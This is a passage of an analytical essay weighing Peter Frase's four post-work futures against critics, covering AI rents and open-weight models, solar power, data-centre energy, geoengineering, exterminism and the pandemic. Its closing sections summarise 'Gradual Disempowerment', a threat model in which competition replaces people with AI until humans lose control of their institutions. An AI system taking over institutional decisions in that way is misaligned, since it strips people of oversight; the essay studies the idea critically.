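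A review in New Politics argued that this society had already arrived. It said Frase's figure for rent, about a third of American GDP, was too low because it left out platforms such as Airbnb and Uber. It also compared the weak demand Frase expects with the sluggish growth economists were already worrying about, and pointed to the many jobs that seem to exist only to process paperwork, such as insurance claims in doctors' offices.

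This is a good argument that rents are large, but a weaker one that rentism has arrived. Uber takes a cut from working drivers, while Frase's model has no such workers left. Slow growth is also poor evidence of rentism, since Benanav attributes it to overcapacity in manufacturing. AI companies haven't yet faced Frase's shortage of customers, because most people still have wages to spend.

AI companies also sell something different from a licence to use a replicator. They run the model, which Demarty calls a firm's "secret sauce", on computers they own or rent, and charge subscriptions or fees for each use. In Frase's story, the captain has a replicator in his quarters, but the law stops him from using it freely. A customer of a closed model never has the model itself, so the company needs few guards or lawyers to stop people copying it. The price is not all rent, because each answer uses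 computing power and electricity. In September 2025, Demarty thought ChatGPT was still losing money.

Frase seems to have been right that owners would also make money from free labour people did in their leisure time. His examples were Facebook, whose users create its content, and a game in which players labelled objects in photographs for an image search engine. Developers later trained generative AI on enormous amounts of text and pictures that people had put online, mostly for other reasons and without payment from the developers.

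Companies such as OpenAI argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. But OpenAI's own terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. This is very close to Boldrin and Levine's example of the cup of coffee, because the company sells the text but keeps some control over what the buyer does with it. The restriction is hard to enforce, since a rival can collect outputs and train on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this.

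Frase treats intellectual property mainly as a weapon of the rich, and Pasquale's objection to this in Commonweal looks stronger now than it did in 2017. Pasquale quotes the legal scholars Justin Hughes and Robert Merges, who defend copyright as one of the few ways for a person to build lasting wealth from their labour alone. He also thought that strong copyright might be one of the few things keeping Facebook and Google from absorbing newspapers. In the disputes over AI training, authors and newspapers are using copyright against some of the richest companies in the world. Frase could reply that writers would not need copyright if everyone had a secure income. But writers don't have that security, and weakening copyright would take away their earnings before anything replaced them.

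Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the clearest challenge to rentism. DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025, and Demarty notes that it was far cheaper to train than its established competitors.

Suppose a charity wants to translate 1,000 pages of advice for tenants, and a closed model and an open-weight one would both do it well enough. The closed model costs 10 cents a page, of which 3 cents covers computing, so the charity pays $100, including $70 for access to the model. With the open-weight model, it pays $30 to rent a computer. The task and the machine's ability are the same in both cases, but paying for access belongs in Frase's rentism, while using the open-weight model is a step towards his communism.

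It is only a step, for a few reasons:

- Someone still owns the computers. If chips or electricity run short, the $30 will rise, and the charity will be dealing with scarcity. Whether it still gets its translation then depends on whether a public body rations computing or the owners sell to whoever pays most.
- The developer decides whether to release the next model. The charity can keep using the one it has, but it probably can't afford to train a better one.
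- The translator who used to do this work loses the commission either way. A free model makes translation cheap without giving her an income.

The P2P Foundation's reviewer expected cheap machines to break the power of the rich. In this example, the machines remove the licence fee, which is a real gain, but don't change who owns the computers or who has money to live on.

Some things would stay scarce even if every AI model were free. Pasquale points out that many of the services people care about most require another person's time, and he objects to Frase's suggestion that dogs and robots might replace nurses. He says positional goods, such as powerful jobs, would also stay scarce, because they are valuable only when not everyone can have them. The charity's tenants can now read about their rights in any language, but translation doesn't add flats in the neighbourhood where they want to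 live, so their landlord can still collect rent on housing, an older kind of rent than fees for using a model.

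## Climate, scarcity and people no longer needed as workers

The scarcity that separates Frase's four societies from one another comes mostly from limited energy and raw materials and a damaged climate. Some things, such as flats in a popular neighbourhood, would be scarce in all four. Frase argues that climate change is unlikely to wipe out humanity, so the question is who will survive it and in what conditions. He treats clean energy as the main thing that could turn scarcity into abundance. Because people have already remade much of the natural world, he wants them to manage it deliberately, for example by taking carbon out of the air or building robots to pollinate crops.

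### Cheap solar power in a warming world

In his 2011 essay in Jacobin, Frase wrote that solar panels were on course to be cheaper than existing sources of electricity by 2020. He was roughly right. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from a new large solar plant at about 38 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about 6 cents in 2020, near the bottom of the range for new fossil-fuel plants. By 2024 it was about 4 cents, some 40% below the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. These figures don't include the cost of storing power for use at night, and an old coal plant whose loans are paid off can still be cheaper to run.

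Cheap solar power has not yet brought emissions down. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put them at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, in an October 2026 assessment reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. For warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their latest pledges would cut them by only 11–15%. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if governments keep their promises.

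UNEP also found that solar and wind power had grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the 2015 Paris Agreement, and fossil fuels more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. The hopeful trend in Frase's essay was therefore real but insufficient.

Frase (2018), in *Geoengineering for the people*, later pointed out that even if people ended both fossil fuels and capitalism immediately, they would still have to live with the carbon already in the air. A society with unlimited solar power could still lose farmland and coastal cities. In his own terms, clean energy is therefore necessary for abundance but doesn't guarantee it.

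Frase's claim about who survives has held up better. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that between 2010 and 2020, mortality from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in the least vulnerable ones. Much of that vulnerability comes from poverty and weak government, as Frase would expect. The finding doesn't show that anyone wants those people dead, which is a separate claim he makes about exterminism.

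### Whether automation uses up the abundance

Galluzzo argues in boundary 2 that full automation would make resources scarce. Machines that did all the work would need much more energy and material, and somewhere to put the waste. He thinks they would expand an already harmful industrial system "by several orders of magnitude". He adds that a 3D printer needs plastic or some other material to shape, unlike the replicator in Star Trek, which makes things out of nothing.

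AI gives a first indication of how much energy automation might use. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the total and 530 terawatt-hours more than in 2024. According to the energy research group Ember, the world's solar output grew by about 474 terawatt-hours in 2024 alone, so a little more than one year's growth in solar power could in principle supply six years' growth in data centres' electricity use.

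Data centres run all night and cluster in a few places, where they can overload the local grid. A region can therefore run short of power even when the world as a whole has plenty.

These numbers don't refute Galluzzo, because today's data centres do almost no physical work, and a fully automated economy would also have to power the robots in its mines, farms and factories. But he offers no calculation for "several orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. The IEA expects the world's total electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. His point about materials is stronger, since copper and land would still be limited even if electricity were cheap.

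Frase's scheme gives each society a single position between abundance and scarcity, so it cannot easily represent cheap solar power alongside AI that uses a lot of electricity. Frase knew that abundance and scarcity could coexist. Galluzzo quotes his remark that we face "a crisis of scarcity and a crisis of abundance at the same time". Considering each resource separately would probably be more useful. In a sunny country, daytime electricity may be close to free while grid connections are scarce and the atmosphere has almost no room for more carbon. An equal society in that position would live under Frase's communism for electricity and under his socialism, with rationing, for carbon.

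### Managing nature

Pasquale, in Commonweal, found the chapters on scarcity the book's most compelling but objected to Frase's view of nature as something to adjust for human benefit. His example is the RoboBee, a tiny drone from Harvard that Frase hopes could pollinate plants where bees have died out. Pasquale doubts that its engineers know everything else that bees do in an ecosystem, and he urges caution about technologies whose side effects nobody understands. He also believes that nature has a value of its own, and he would consider a garden full of RoboBees a tragedy even if they pollinated it well.

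Frase (2019) answers objections of this kind, though not Pasquale's in particular, in *By Any Means Necessary*, first published in Jacobin in 2017. His main example is nitrogen. Plants need it in a form that for millions of years came almost entirely from soil bacteria. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber developed a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser. Factories now produce more usable nitrogen than the soil does, and Frase thinks a world of more than seven billion people could hardly give this up. He calls it humanity's first great geoengineering project and argues that no untouched nature remains, so people can only choose whether to manage the world well or badly.

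This is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave nature alone, but Pasquale doesn't want that. He agrees that there was never a pristine landscape to save, and worries about how much faster technology now changes things than nature does. The history of nitrogen supports him at least as much as it supports Frase, who admits that excess nitrogen does serious damage that scientists are still working out how to fix. Nature could also have value in itself even though people have already altered it.

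The dispute is sharper over geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's systems to counteract climate change. Some methods take carbon dioxide out of the air. Others reflect sunlight. One proposal would shade the Great Barrier Reef by using ships to spray salt particles from seawater into the clouds. Frase supports geoengineering alongside an end to fossil fuels. He accepts that its side effects could make things worse, but he fears that if the left refuses to discuss it, billionaires and unaccountable officials will decide how to use it.

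One socialist reply, New Politics' *Socialist Case Against Climate Geoengineering*, argues that the harm from geoengineering would fall unequally. Frase had a similar worry, telling Chardronnet that someone might invent a fix that helps Europe and North America without caring what it does to the climate of Bangladesh or Central Africa.

They differ more over whether geoengineering would become an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Frase writes that nobody apart from a few "charlatans" sees it as an alternative to zero-carbon energy. But the article in New Politics cites Lamar Smith, then a US congressman, who wanted to use it as exactly that.

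UNEP's new figures strengthen part of Frase's case. Once warming has passed 1.5°C, bringing temperatures back down almost certainly means removing carbon dioxide from the air. This supports carbon removal much more strongly than it supports blocking sunlight, which lowers the temperature but leaves the carbon dioxide in the air.

### The argument for exterminism

Frase's darkest future depends on both of his crises happening at once. In this future, robots free the rich from needing the poor as workers, but the poor still depend on the rich and could rise up and take their property. In a line Szetela quotes from the book, the poor become "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

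Frase thinks the elite could respond in several ways, each less humane than the last. It could share some of its wealth, but sharing may bring scarcity back into the lives of the rich, and he expects it to encourage further demands, as he believes the welfare state did. It could retreat to gated communities and private islands, protected by drones and hired guards, but someone might one day break through. From the elite's point of view, the only permanent solution would be to kill everyone else.

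The book supports this with a comparison by the economist Wassily Leontief, which Green quotes. Engines replaced horses, and the number of horses in the United States fell from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. Frase imagines that the survivors could afterwards dismantle their killing machines and settle into communism. He says that as a descendant of Europeans in America he has some idea of what that would be like, because he is "the beneficiary of a genocide".

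Comparing workers with horses is misleading. Unlike workers, horses belonged to the people who stopped needing them, and they had no votes, property or relatives in the army. A horse population can also shrink a great deal in sixty years if owners stop breeding replacements, which is very different from a war against the poor.

People who aren't needed as workers can also be safe. Most retired people will never work for an employer again, yet rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and medical care. Pensioners have votes, savings and families, and many people think they deserve support. Frase could reply that these protections come from a society that still needs workers to pay taxes and serve in the army. That may be right, but his conclusion then depends on how well laws and loyalties would last once labour was no longer needed, and he doesn't establish that they would collapse.

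Whether the elite would share depends a lot on how severe the scarcity is. Suppose 100 people live on the output of machines that one of them owns, and everyone needs at least one unit of goods a year. If the machines produce 150 units, the owner can support the other 99 people and keep 51. If heat and drought reduce output to 110, the owner keeps 11. At 100, the owner keeps one unit, the same as everyone else. So continued warming makes exterminism more tempting, and cheap solar power makes it less tempting even if it doesn't make anyone more generous.

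The retreat behind walls is the best-supported part of the argument. Joe Gill, in People's World, pointed to the thousands who die in the Mediterranean or the Mexican desert trying to reach richer countries. Those countries have working democracies, and their voters have often supported strict border controls. Elections protect people who can vote in them, but the people Frase thinks are in most danger may live elsewhere.

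Somebody has to carry out a deliberate mass killing, and soldiers and police officers mostly come from the population they would be told to kill. Frase's answer is that drones could do it instead. The New Statesman took this seriously, arguing that killer robots would let people distance themselves from future genocides. But automated killing is an extra assumption, because a country could automate all its farms and factories and still have an army of people who might refuse orders or overthrow the elite.

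Frase also treats the elite as one actor here, although he doubts that the rich in a rentist society could cooperate even to fund a guaranteed income. Rival governments and companies would have at least as much trouble agreeing on a genocide. Neglect is much easier because it requires no agreement. In his summary, Pasquale writes that systematic killing "could" follow, but that malign neglect is "virtually guaranteed".

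That distinction explains much of the disagreement among reviewers. In the passage reprinted by e-flux Conversations, Purdy says that exterminism is "in a sense" already here, although his phrase "a somewhat hysterical dystopia", which World of Books quotes, sounds like a dismissal. His best example is the abandonment of Black neighbourhoods in northern American cities after industry no longer needed their residents. He also mentions drone assassinations, which are weaker evidence because governments choose the targets as suspected terrorists, not as surplus workers.

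The New Inquiry's reviewer thought exterminism felt the most familiar of the four futures, citing prisons, militarised police and guarded enclaves. New Politics' reviewer disagreed and thought rentism already dominated the economy. The New Inquiry's examples show that rich societies abandon and exclude people, and sometimes kill them, but not that there is a trend towards killing people because machines have taken their jobs.

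### The pandemic as a test

Frase applied these ideas to COVID-19 in March 2020, as it spread through the United States. In the Jacobin article *The Rise of the Party of Death*, he argued that public health required people to stay at home, but an economy built on profit and growth could not tolerate this. The "Party of Death" was his name for those in the ruling class, mostly but not only Republicans, who would accept deaths to protect profits. He called on the left to respond with "disaster socialism", using the emergency to win lasting changes.

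That spring, Spiro returned to his 2016 review and said that Frase now saw exterminism, one of his futures, "playing out in real time". Spiro added that Democrats had also put people at risk by urging them to vote in person in the Illinois, Florida and Arizona primaries. He didn't think the outcome was fixed. He noted that the Great Depression had led to the New Deal, whereas after the 2008 crash private equity firms bought up the homes people had lost.

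The pandemic fits exterminism poorly, though. In Frase's theory the elite no longer needs workers, but in 2020 employers and politicians wanted people back at work because they needed them. Governments classed nurses, shop assistants and delivery drivers as essential. New Labor Forum's *Is Care Work Already the Future* (2021) argues that the crisis revealed how indispensable care work was. Risking workers' lives for profit is much older than automation, and critics of capitalism can explain it without the idea of surplus people.

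Two things about the pandemic fit Frase's argument better. A job can be essential while the person doing it is easy to replace, so an employer may need a warehouse staffed without caring much who falls ill there. The virus was also most dangerous to old people, many of whom had retired. Commentators who suggested that the old should accept more risk for the sake of the economy came close to saying that people who no longer worked mattered less.

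Government spending at the time counts against him. In the same month as Frase's article, the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, which sent cheques to most households and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Frase had cited a warning of 30% unemployment, but the official rate peaked at just under 15%. Millions of people could not work, and a government with a Republican president and Senate paid them anyway. The payments were temporary, and everyone expected to need those workers again, but they were still a form of sharing, the first option on Frase's list and one he had thought unlikely.

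### Later arguments about lost leverage

Two works from 2025 also discuss what happens to people when nobody needs their labour, but neither argument depends on scarcity. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them than one that relies on taxing their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. In their account, powerful people no longer gain anything by investing in the poor, though they neither fear them nor compete with them for food.

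*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, goes further. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Competition pushes each institution to replace people with AI, and as people lose influence in one, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the others. This can happen without any elite planning it, and elites may not benefit. Owners who let AI run their companies because their rivals do could end up with as little control as everyone else.

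All three arguments start from the idea that being needed protects people, and the objection about pensioners applies to each. But different evidence would support them. Frase's argument would look more likely if scarcity worsened and the rich became more afraid of the poor. Drago and Laine's would look more likely if governments that earned a lot from AI began to neglect schools and hospitals, even in good times. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues would look more likely if people in charge could no longer change what their own institutions did.

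Drago and Laine also disagree with Frase about whether people should try to stay useful as workers. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that strengthens human workers, so that ordinary people keep some economic power. Frase wants to free people from having to work, and would protect them with a basic income and a change in who owns the machines. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, his plan would also need a way for people who do no work to keep control of the institutions that pay them.
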